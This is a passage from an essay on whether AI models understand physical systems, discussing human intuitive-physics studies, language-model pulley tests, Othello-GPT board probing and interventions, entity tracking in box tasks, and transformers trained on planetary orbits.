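People also stop simulating a system when they find a rule that works better. Schwartz and Black gave people problems about rows of connected gears. At first, people imagined the gears turning one at a time, but then they noticed that neighboring gears always turn in opposite directions and used that rule from then on. In a row of 101 gears, the last turns the same way as the first because there are 100 reversals between them. Someone who works this out from the rule doesn't track the individual gears, but arguably understands the row better than someone who does.

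### A physics engine in the head

The machines in these experiments have only a few parts. Battaglia and colleagues wanted to explain how people judge more cluttered scenes, such as a stack of dishes that looks about to topple. They proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. The engine starts from an estimate of where the objects are and repeatedly applies simple physical rules over short steps of time. Because eyesight doesn't give exact positions, it runs the scene several times from slightly different starting points. A person's judgment is then an average over these runs:

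J = (1/n) Σ f(sᵢ).

Here n is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final state of run i, and f measures the quantity in question, such as the proportion of blocks that have fallen.

In their first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of a physics program to which they had added two kinds of uncertainty. The blocks' positions varied by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and a force about as strong as a light tap could disturb the tower. The program's output correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the added uncertainty, the program gave the physically correct answers, but the correlation was only 0.64. People were right about 66% of the time. One tower would stand, but almost any small shift would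 bring it down. People rated it among the least stable, as the program with added uncertainty predicted.

With the same settings, the program also predicted which way people expected the towers to fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of the towers. It did nearly as well when some blocks were ten times heavier than others, and when people judged which color of blocks was more likely to fall off a table after a bump. A rival model based on visible features, such as the number and height of the blocks, matched people's answers less well in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in the answers that people base each judgment on only about three to seven runs.

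These results are some of the best evidence for premise 1, since the proposed engine consists of objects, their states and a rule for updating them. But they show only that the program and the people give similar answers. Davis and Marcus point out that someone could predict a pendulum's motion with either a physics engine or a formula and get the same answer. Response times and eye movements provide more evidence about the process, and in the pulley experiments they suggested that people reason piecemeal. Piecemeal reasoning seems unlikely to work for a collapsing tower, where a force at one end can affect the other end and the forces keep changing.

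### Errors, and answers that need no simulation

Around 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked people to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a spiral enclosure. The ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways once it is out. Many people, including physics students, drew a curve. Many also choose the wrong path for a cannonball that falls from a flying blimp. The cannonball moves forward as it drops because it keeps the blimp's forward speed. McCloskey and Alfonso Caramazza argued that people hold a pre-Newtonian theory of motion, in which a moving object carries an "impetus" that keeps it on its path. If so, people might track a ball's state but use the wrong rule to predict its next state.

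Simulation theorists reply that these errors depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In one experiment, people drew the path a pendulum's weight would take if its string were cut in mid-swing. Many of the drawings were not even roughly right, but people were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. Ullman reports that the classic errors are largely absent when people see realistic moving scenes. Davis and Marcus object that if people use the right physics for the bucket but not for the drawing, the theory can't predict how they will do on a new task until someone works out when people simulate.

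Some errors also occur outside the laboratory. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver, once slipped off a boat into a harbor wearing one lead weight belt and carrying two more, and immediately sank to the bottom. Lawson already knew that a single belt leaves a diver barely buoyant.

The most direct objection to premise 1 is that people often don't need to simulate at all. Davis and Marcus imagine an eel in a closed fish tank. Anyone can tell that the eel will stay in the tank, but simulating this would require knowing how eels swim and checking that every possible swim ends inside. It would be even harder to simulate oddly shaped objects in a closed box that someone shakes violently, yet they obviously stay inside too. The rule that things in a closed container stay there covers both cases. Davis and Marcus suspect that people also use a rule for some pulley questions. For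 example, nobody needs to imagine the rope moving to know that a heavier weight takes more force to lift.

A defender of premise 1 could fairly answer that "in the tank" is also a state, but this makes the premise less informative. The person has recognized that the eel's exact position and speed don't matter to the question, and a system that tracked both perfectly might not have identified that. If "in the tank" counts as a state, choosing what to track is a large part of understanding, and premise 1 doesn't explain how people choose.

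In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) showed people a ball above a set of obstacles, asked where it would land, and then tested their memory for the position of one obstacle. The researchers' model starts with only the ball and the floor, and adds an obstacle when the imagined ball comes close to it. The model's predictions of which obstacles people would remember had a correlation of 0.87 with their recall.

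A follow-up compared this just-in-time model with a rival theory in which people represent only the objects that make a difference to the answer. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing which of five sections of the ground it landed in. People tended to remember these obstacles, as the just-in-time model predicted. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with what people remembered, compared with −0.65 for the rival theory's. The result weakens the argument that real scenes contain too much for people to simulate, although these scenes were static and had only one ball. It also suggests that the record people keep is far from complete. According to *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026), people also seem to simplify the objects they do include by filling in their hollows, which leads them to expect collisions too early.

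Some errors about probability are harder to reconcile with simulation. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed 60 people clips of a pink ball falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. The clips stopped after 0.7 seconds, before the two could collide. People estimated how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass. At another point in the experiment, they saw the same scene and estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the pink ball *and* the pink ball would end up on the grass. A collision is only one of the ways for the ball to end up on the grass, so the two events together can't be more likely than the ball ending up there. Yet people's average estimate was 44.7% for both events and 37.4% for the grass alone.

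People who estimated probabilities only by counting simulations would not rate "the cannonball hits the ball and the ball lands on the grass" as more likely than "the ball lands on the grass." If the ball lands on the grass in four runs out of ten, it can't both be hit by the cannonball and land there in five. The difference between the two estimates stayed at about 7 percentage points with 180 new participants and three different wordings, and it ranged from about 4 to 10 points in three other kinds of scene.

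Bass and colleagues (2022) answer that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. Someone asked about the pink ball alone might leave out the cannonball and imagine the ball dropping into the hole, while a question about a collision would lead them to include the cannonball. This would preserve the simulation theory, but it would also mean that the wording of a question can change which objects a person tracks. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues suggest that people might instead combine their simulations in a biased way.

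Ullman finds no strong consensus in the field, but several recent accounts combine simulation with heuristics. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke, 2025) likewise describes mechanical reasoning as a composite skill. The evidence is therefore a much better fit for the weaker claim that understanding often involves tracking states than for the claim that understanding is the same thing as tracking states.

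### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found it to be much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

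Seeing a device probably adds to the illusion of understanding it, because the device supplies details that the person's own model lacks. A cyclist can look down and see where the chain goes, and may think they already knew this. People can also use a device well without a good model of it. Someone can zip up a coat for fifty years without knowing how the slider forces the teeth together. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a network's internal record with the detailed model that people feel they have, because for many everyday machines they have only fragments of one.

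### Pulley problems for language models

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted the pulley task for language models. They asked the models about a pulley system's *mechanical advantage*, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but must pull two meters of rope for every meter the weight rises. The models worked from source code in TikZ, a text language for drawing diagrams, and received no pictures. Each rope, pulley and weight had its own block of code.

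Robertson and Wolff made two pulley systems for each mechanical advantage from 1 to 5, and three versions of each system by adding pulleys that only redirect the rope. They also varied the ceiling height, pulley radius and rope thickness, none of which affects the mechanical advantage, and added unconnected parts as distractors. They gave each model all 810 resulting diagrams five times. GPT-4o gave the exact answer 26.1% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 23.7%, GPT-4 23.4% and a version of GPT-4 with vision 23.1%. Random guessing among the five values would give 20%.

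The wrong answers followed a pattern. The models' estimates tended to rise with the true advantage, especially GPT-4o's, and did not change with the ceiling height or the thickness of the rope. But the number of pulleys predicted the estimates best. When Robertson and Wolff controlled for it and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose significantly with the true advantage. They conclude that the models relied largely on counting pulleys. Counting is often roughly right because systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater advantage, but it fails when an added pulley only changes the rope's direction.

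To test whether the models considered how the parts were connected, the researchers paired each working system with a scrambled one that had the same parts in random places. The models picked the working system as the one with the greater mechanical advantage 81% of the time on average, ranging from 71% for GPT-4o to 92% for Claude 3 Opus. Their explanations were weaker. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the system had more pulleys, when both had three.

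Robertson and Wolff then replaced the scrambled systems with tidy ones whose parts were connected so that pulling the rope had no effect on the weight. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were still available in the same versions, and they scored 55% and 46%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's small advantage over guessing was probably a fluke, because the model didn't tend to get the same pairs right when the two systems swapped sides.

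Robertson and Wolff call the models' use of world models brittle because it failed when only the connections showed which system worked. A model that traced the force from the hand to the weight, as people seem to do, should have detected the break however tidy the diagram was. But the researchers examined only the models' outputs, so a model might have represented the connections without using them. They also didn't give the code to people, who might struggle with it too. People do well with pictures. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that nine college students got nearly 90% of pulley questions right, while 26 models averaged about 50%.

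All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the closest test of current models involves other mechanisms. In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) gave 30 models still pictures in which someone pushes a ball and may set off a chain of seesaws, pendulums and dominoes. The models had to identify which people in the scene would die. The pictures come in pairs that differ in one quantity, such as the width of a counterweight, and this difference determines whether one person dies. A model that gave the same answer for both pictures would be right about that person half the time.

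On the full set of 854 pictures, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra were right about that person 75% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 61% of the time. On a smaller set of 124, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% and the best Gemini 4 model scored 71%. Three Claude models did only slightly better on the smaller set when given exact coordinates instead of pictures. But when Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation and supplied the numbers it required, the leading models' scores rose to between 80% and 92%. The models could generally use the deciding quantity but often failed to work it out themselves.

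These results don't show that people would do better. Ferrara chose scenes close to a tipping point, where small errors matter most, and didn't test people on them. Some of the necessary quantities, such as a ball's speed on arrival, aren't visible in a still picture. Even with the block towers, which were a simpler kind of scene, people judged correctly only 66% of the time.

### What "human-like" can fairly demand

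Human-like understanding shouldn't require a complete and accurate record of a system's states, since many people would then fail to understand their own bicycles. It shouldn't require human mistakes either. Many physics students wrongly predict that a ball leaving a spiral tube will keep curving, but a network's correct prediction of a straight path is no reason to deny that it understands. One could require that the network use the same process as people, but psychologists still disagree about what that process is.

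It is fairer to expect machines to show the flexibility that people show despite their patchy models. People can simulate a tilted glass, use a rule for the eel, and switch from simulation to a rule for a row of gears. When they reason about a pulley system, they trace the effect of the pull from one part to the next. A machine with human-like understanding of pulleys should be able to notice a break in that causal chain, even if it gets some forces wrong.

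It is less clear that the machine should have to explain its answers well. GPT-4 chose the right pulley system and gave a false reason, but people also put the bucket in the right place and then draw the wrong path. The important difference is that people can place the bucket well only if their judgment reflects how the weight really moves, whereas the language models no longer succeeded once the broken systems looked tidy. A good test should therefore change the mechanism while keeping its appearance much the same. Researchers should also give people the same test before they call a machine's failures unlike ours.

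## Whether models store, use and update states

The pulley experiments measured only the language models' answers. Premise 2, that some AI models track objects, states and transitions internally, is about what happens before the answer.

### When an internal pattern represents a state

Machine learning researchers often call any activity between a network's input and its output a "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues for a stricter sense, close to the one cognitive scientists use when they say that an animal has an internal map of its surroundings. Yetman's conditions, a similar set that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023, and the usual precautions for using probes together suggest four requirements:

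1. An observer can decode the state from the pattern.
2. The decoding is not the probe's own doing.
3. The model uses the pattern as information about the state.
4. The pattern can be in error about the state.

The reason for the first is that a pattern can't stand in for something it has no connection with. Yetman measures the connection by *mutual information*. If R is the pattern and z is the fact in question,

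I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows R. If a disc is equally likely to be black or white, H(z) is 1 bit. A pattern that settles the color leaves no uncertainty and so carries 1 bit, while a pattern that has nothing to do with the color carries 0.

Carrying information about something is a very weak requirement. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody would call it a map of the ink. A network that only passed along the list of moves would also carry all the information about the board. The second requirement rules out cases where the probe itself computes the board from that list. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

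A probe can also score well because most of its questions are easy. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an influential early attempt to read object states, such as whether a chest in a story is empty, from language models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) write in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that later work showed most of the 2021 paper's reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

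The third requirement is that the system's use of a state depend on what the state represents. Using a map to choose a turn depends on what the map shows, but using it to soak up spilled milk depends only on the paper. Interventions test whether a network meets this requirement.

The fourth is included because a record of a board can be false, just as a fuel gauge can show a full tank when the tank is empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state, together with the right background conditions, guarantees that it is so. On this theory no state could carry false information, so representation would have to involve something more than carrying information. Beckmann and Queloz report one proposal for what more is needed, which is that training selects internal patterns for what they contribute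 and so gives each pattern a job that it can fail to do.

Harding requires that a representation be capable of error, and Yetman does not. Yetman's reason is that accuracy and success don't always go together. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on the highways. This is a good argument against explaining every failure by a false representation. But it doesn't show that a representation could be incapable of error, because the map is wrong about most of the city.

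### Othello-GPT

The founding case for premise 2 is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer network only on lists of Othello moves. They gave each of the 60 playable squares an arbitrary label (the four in the center start out occupied), so nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbors or that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The first version's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

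To see whether memorization could explain this, the researchers trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which began with a disc on C5. C5 is one of four opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Each missing game is a rotation or reflection of one that starts differently, but a network could use that symmetry only if it had learned how the squares are laid out.

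Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which had one hidden layer, had error rates as low as 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. On the untrained network, their error rate was at least 25%. A probe that could work out the board from the moves by itself should have done much better than that, because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves.

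Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because their labels were wrong. The network codes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. If Black opens at C5, the move traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black, leaving four black discs and one white disc, on E4. White moves next, so the network codes E4 as "mine" and the other four as "yours". After White's reply, every disc that has kept its color gets the opposite label. "Black" therefore alternates between "mine" and "yours" from turn to turn, and no fixed weighted sum can switch between the two. With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white.

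The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar representations of the board.

Probes can't show that the network uses its record of the board, so both teams also intervened. In the same opening, after Black plays C5, White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, C6 would be illegal, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the network uses this record, changing D5 from "yours" to "mine" should change its predictions to match. No legal game reaches the altered board, because Black's first move has to flip a disc.

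Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported the altered board. They had to repeat this at several layers because later layers partly restored the original position. They then counted the network's mistakes, which were illegal moves it listed as legal and legal moves it left out. On 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, the unaltered network averaged 2.68 mistakes when judged against the altered board, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. A harder test used 1,000 boards that legal play could not reach, so no game in the training data could have led to them. On these, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

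Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the activity, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. The average number of mistakes was 0.10 when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

The interventions also show that the network's representation of the board can be wrong, and that its moves then fit the wrong board. It would be useful to know whether its rare natural mistakes arise in the same way, with the network choosing a move that is illegal on the actual board but legal on the one it represents.

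### From a decodable board to a represented one

Beckmann and Queloz use these results to make three arguments against the jet-stream objection, which is that an observer can decode jet streams from a climate model even though the model doesn't understand them.

The *argument from linearity* is that a network could have encoded the board in a way that no weighted sum could recover, but Othello-GPT has a separate direction for each state of each square and organizes them from the player's perspective, as the logic of the game suggests. A skeptic can reply that whether a representation looks linear depends on the labels, as the change from "black" to "mine" showed. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of the distance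 or a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

The *argument from isomorphism* concerns how the directions are arranged. When Beckmann and Queloz projected the linear probes' directions onto a flat plane, the directions for neighboring squares lay next to each other, and the rows and columns formed a recognizable grid. An ordinary program could instead store neighboring squares at unrelated memory addresses and use a separate rule to find neighbors.

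Part of the grid pattern may come from the method of probing, since Li and colleagues had found a weaker and more jumbled grid even without a trained network. Nobody has shown that the network uses this arrangement to choose its moves. The network may also encode the layout in other places, since Yuan and Søgaard found that the input codes for nearby squares cluster together too. An ordinary program can represent a board without such a grid, so the case that Othello-GPT represents the board doesn't depend on finding one.

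The *argument from causal efficacy*, which relies on the interventions, is by far the strongest of the three because it is the only one that tests whether the network uses the board.

Even so, a climate model meets these standards better than the objection assumes. A jet stream is a band of fast wind, and climate models store wind speeds, so a weighted sum of stored numbers could pick one out. The arrangement of the stored numbers matches the arrangement of the places they describe. If somebody shifted the simulated winds, the simulated storms would shift with them. The simulation can also be wrong, for example when a simulated jet stream is too far north. It seems fair to conclude that the model represents jet streams. Anyone who accepts this but denies that the model understands them has a reason to reject premise 1, which equates understanding with tracking states, rather than premise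 2.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that Othello-GPT treats the squares as a connected system, citing maps by Li and colleagues that show how much each square's recorded state contributed to the network's preferred move. In the version trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. In the version trained on championship games, distant squares mattered too, much as an expert's move depends on the whole board. But the championship version tracked the board less accurately. Probes of its internal state got at least 9.4% of squares wrong, about six per board, and it made far more illegal moves. Its sensitivity to distant squares could reflect strategy, but some of it could be noise.

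### Records that a model only partly relies on

Othello-GPT doesn't rely on its internal representation of the board equally throughout the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's legal-move predictions were correct. If the network computed its moves from the board, the board should have been correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct first, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when the researchers checked only the squares that made the moves legal. The board representation also became less accurate late in the game.

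A shortcut would explain this, because most of the few squares still empty near the end of the game are legal moves. A network could often identify legal moves just from which squares are empty and what surrounds them. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model may switch between tracking the world and using simpler heuristics. "Switch" may be too strong, because intervening on the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still reduced the average number of mistakes from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs more than one mechanism, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board representation to correct it.

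Full-sized language models can also build a record but make little use of it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned a fruit to each point of a grid. They showed models a walk across the grid as a list of fruits, such as "lime, fig, apple", without showing the grid itself. The models then had to learn from a few examples to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. They did much better after seeing other complete problems of the same type, with the fruits in different places.

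Probes identified neighboring fruits about equally well with and without the extra problems, so the problems didn't give the models a better map. But the map's location within the models' activity changed, and erasing it did more damage than before, relative to erasing something unrelated. The models apparently built the map either way but relied on it more after being given examples of such a map in use, a difference that probing alone would not have detected.

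### How Othello-GPT arrives at the board

Premise 2 also requires transitions. A person who follows an Othello game keeps the current board in mind, flips the trapped discs after each move and discards the old position. Othello-GPT can't do this because it is a transformer, a type of network in which information moves only upward through the layers. The finished board for move 20 sits in a high layer, where the low layers that begin work on move 21 can't reach it. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. After each move, it has to work out the board again from the list of moves.

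Working out which squares are empty is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The probes were already 98.9% accurate about this after the network's first step of gathering information from earlier moves. Colors are harder, because later moves can flip discs. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents which discs the latest move has just flipped, as well as the resulting board, and that the flip information affects its predictions. Removing the "flipped" signal from a disc cut the average number of mistakes, judged by the board without that flip, from 1.686 to 0.486. The network's record of the board lags a little, however. When Li and colleagues used probes of moderate size, squares were hardest to read just after they had changed and again when they had stayed the same for a long time.

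Othello's rule for flipping discs fits in one sentence, but the network seems to have learned something much longer. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 training program led by Nanda, traced a single neuron that carries out roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only those squares, so the network needs other neurons one column over. It is also sometimes wrong, because it applies even when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and other rules have to correct the mistake in later layers.

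The report found a similar collection of separate rules in how the network gets from the state of the board to the legal moves. A total of 1,036 disc arrangements can make some move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early on. The report's best guess was that the network combines many such rules rather than using a single procedure for the whole board, although it could not rule out such a procedure.

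This finding is compatible with Othello-GPT having a board representation. Yetman notes that the same representation can work within very different algorithms, and the interventions show that the represented board affects the moves, however the network computes it. The finding matters more for whether the network has learned how the board changes. Othello-GPT records the state accurately, but it probably hasn't learned the rule connecting one state to the next in the form a player learns it. One commenter on the report thought that a bag of heuristics might be close to the best this architecture can do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes succeed even on a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer, which can't apply one flip after another.

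### Objects in boxes

Othello-GPT is a small network that does one thing. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how general language models handle changes, using short texts about seven numbered boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. Most of the published results are for CodeLlama-13B, with Llama 3.1 70B for comparison.

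If the model updated a picture of the scene as it read, the location of every object should be readable at the end, whichever box the question was about. The researchers trained 100 linear probes, one for each object in the data set, to predict which box the object was in, if any. They scored the probes only on objects that a text mentioned, because a probe that always predicted "not in any box" would be right for most of the 100 objects. On the mentioned objects, accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box in question reached about 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Other probes could easily identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the model had that information, but it had not sorted the objects by box.

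Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant pieces from the whole text at once, when it reaches the question. If it had instead applied the instructions for the queried box one at a time, from layer to layer, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they weren't.

Othello-GPT is a reason for some caution here. Linear probes failed on it too, until someone tried labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours", and the model might encode the boxes in an equally unexpected way. But Tang and colleagues didn't rely on the probes alone. They also worked out how the model handles the instructions and used this to predict mistakes that nobody had looked for.

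The model handles "put" much as it handles the opening list. It records where in the text the object and its box appear together, then uses that position to find the object's name when answering the question. For "remove", the model instead attaches a kind of tag to the removed object's name, which makes that object a less likely answer. When the researchers erased the tag, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box's number had no effect. The tag therefore suppresses the object regardless of which box the instruction named. This shortcut always gave the right answer in the original texts because each object existed only once, so an object removed from its box was not in any other box.

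Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should fail:

- The hat is in Box 3, the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 49%.
- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, the text says to remove the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. The models wrongly left out the remaining pill 56% and 27% of the time.
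- The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. The models left out the peach 62% and 1% of the time.

The hat is a slightly unfair case, since a person might also wonder what an instruction to remove something from the wrong box meant. The two pills are a clearer case. When the researchers erased the tag in cases CodeLlama-13B had failed, the missing object came back 66% of the time for the hat and 73% for the pill, but only 24% for the peach. They suggest the peach also requires the model to put two instructions in the right order, which erasing a tag can't do.

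Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger one made fewer mistakes of every kind, so newer models may well do better. The result still illustrates how a model can give correct answers about changing states while following a different rule from the one that governs the changes.

### Swaps and stories

Transformers can combine changes correctly when a task can't be solved any other way. Tang and colleagues, and Drożdż and Heilbron, both describe experiments from 2025 in which Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas trained transformers on sequences of rearrangements. The task resembles the game in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups and the cups are swapped. If the ball starts under the first cup, swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third leaves it in third place, while the same swaps in the opposite order leave it in second. A model that ignored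 the order of the swaps could not distinguish these cases.

These models learned to combine the rearrangements through their layers. One method is an *associative scan*, which works because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. The network can merge neighboring pairs, then merge the results, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging and 64 take six, so a network with few layers can still follow a long sequence. This method preserves the order of the changes, though it isn't how a person watches the cups. Tang and colleagues suspect that language models don't do the same with boxes because the instructions name the objects, so a model can usually find the answer by looking up a name.

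Drożdż and Heilbron studied stories in more natural language, in which a character tidies a room and moves up to four objects among containers such as a bag, a drawer and a basket. They also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and then 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object had ended up. People were right 75.3% of the time when naming the place and 79.3% when choosing between two continuations. Their accuracy in naming the place fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex ones they saw.

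The researchers measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the correct continuation than to an incorrect one. The smallest model to match people, from the Pythia family, had only 410 million parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Accuracy in this family rose from 53.5% for a model with 70 million parameters, barely better than guessing, to 89.6% for one with 12 billion. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no mistakes at any level of complexity. Replacing the objects with made-up words, or with unlikely objects such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, so the models weren't just relying on where objects usually go.

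This is good evidence that language models can answer questions about changing states better than people can under time pressure, but weaker evidence that they track the states. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is always the last place where the character put the object, so a reader who can search the text needs to find only one sentence. People had to answer from memory after the story ended, whereas a transformer can draw on every earlier word while it answers, which may be why complexity hurt people's performance but hardly affected the largest models. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they examined only the models' outputs, and that the models might be using shallower methods than keeping a running record of the scene.

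### Answers assembled on demand

If state tracking means keeping a record of a system and updating it as the system changes, CodeLlama-13B doesn't track the boxes. It seems to have no record of the scene until the question arrives, and then it represents the contents of one box fairly accurately.

This could still count even though the model assembles the answer late. Othello-GPT also works out its board from the list of moves every time, and most people who accept premise 2 accept it because of Othello-GPT. But Othello-GPT produces the whole board after every move, without needing a question about a particular square, because almost any square could affect which moves are legal. The just-in-time experiments with a falling ball suggest that people don't always keep a complete record either.

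It matters more whether the late assembly applies the transitions correctly. A bank could keep a running balance for each customer, or store the deposits and withdrawals and add them up when someone asks. Both methods give the same balance because the order of the payments doesn't affect the sum. With boxes the order does matter, since putting a peach in a box and then removing it leaves the box without a peach, while the reverse leaves it with one. It also matters which box an instruction is about. A method that accounts for both order and box could reasonably count as tracking, even if it computes the state only at the end. CodeLlama-13B's method often ignores both. Llama 3.1 70B got the order right almost every time with the peach, but removed the other pill in more than a quarter of cases.

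Assembling answers on demand also has a drawback, even when the method is sound. Someone who keeps the whole scene in mind can notice that two boxes are now empty before anyone asks. A model that gathers information only for the box in question would have to go through the text again for every box, and it might never notice something it wasn't asked about.

A model can avoid much of this by writing things down. Tang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step written reasoning helps with boxes by dividing a long series of changes into short stretches. If a model writes down what is in every box after each instruction, its notes form a record that changes as the boxes do. Whether that satisfies premise 2 depends on what "internally" refers to. In the framework of Chen, Grimm and colleagues, one could take the system to be the network alone or the network together with its notes, and the record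 would be internal only to the second.

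## Whether models that predict orbits have the law of gravitation

CodeLlama-13B often gave right answers about boxes while using the wrong rule for how their contents change. Planets allow a stricter test because physicists know the law that governs their motion. A network trained on orbits might learn only to predict the next position correctly. It might also represent the variables that determine that position, and perhaps even the law that relates those variables to the motion.

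Kepler and Newton show how these can come apart. To predict where Mars will be, Kepler needed the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse, the planet's place on it, and a rule for how its speed varies along the way. Newton's variables are positions, velocities and masses, and the law that links them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet going around one star, both methods give the same positions. But suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. Nothing about the Earth's ellipse tells us what would happen next. Newton's law implies that the speed needed to escape from the Sun at our distance would drop from 42 to 30 kilometers per second. The Earth already moves at 30, so it would leave and never return.

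### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict positions also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies every week or every six months. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that each planet had stayed put.

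The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further on a small set of new examples) to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied 1% of the true forces. The network predicted the remaining forces poorly.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of them were

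F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

where m₁ is the planet's mass. The first leaves out both the distance and the star's mass. It hardly depends on the planet's mass either, because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If the masses are in solar units, the formula gives practically the same force on every planet, wherever it is. In the second formula, the force on a given planet rises and falls as the planet moves outward, and sometimes turns negative. It is as strong at 7.28 times the Earth's distance from the Sun as at the Earth's distance, where Newton's law makes it 53 times weaker.

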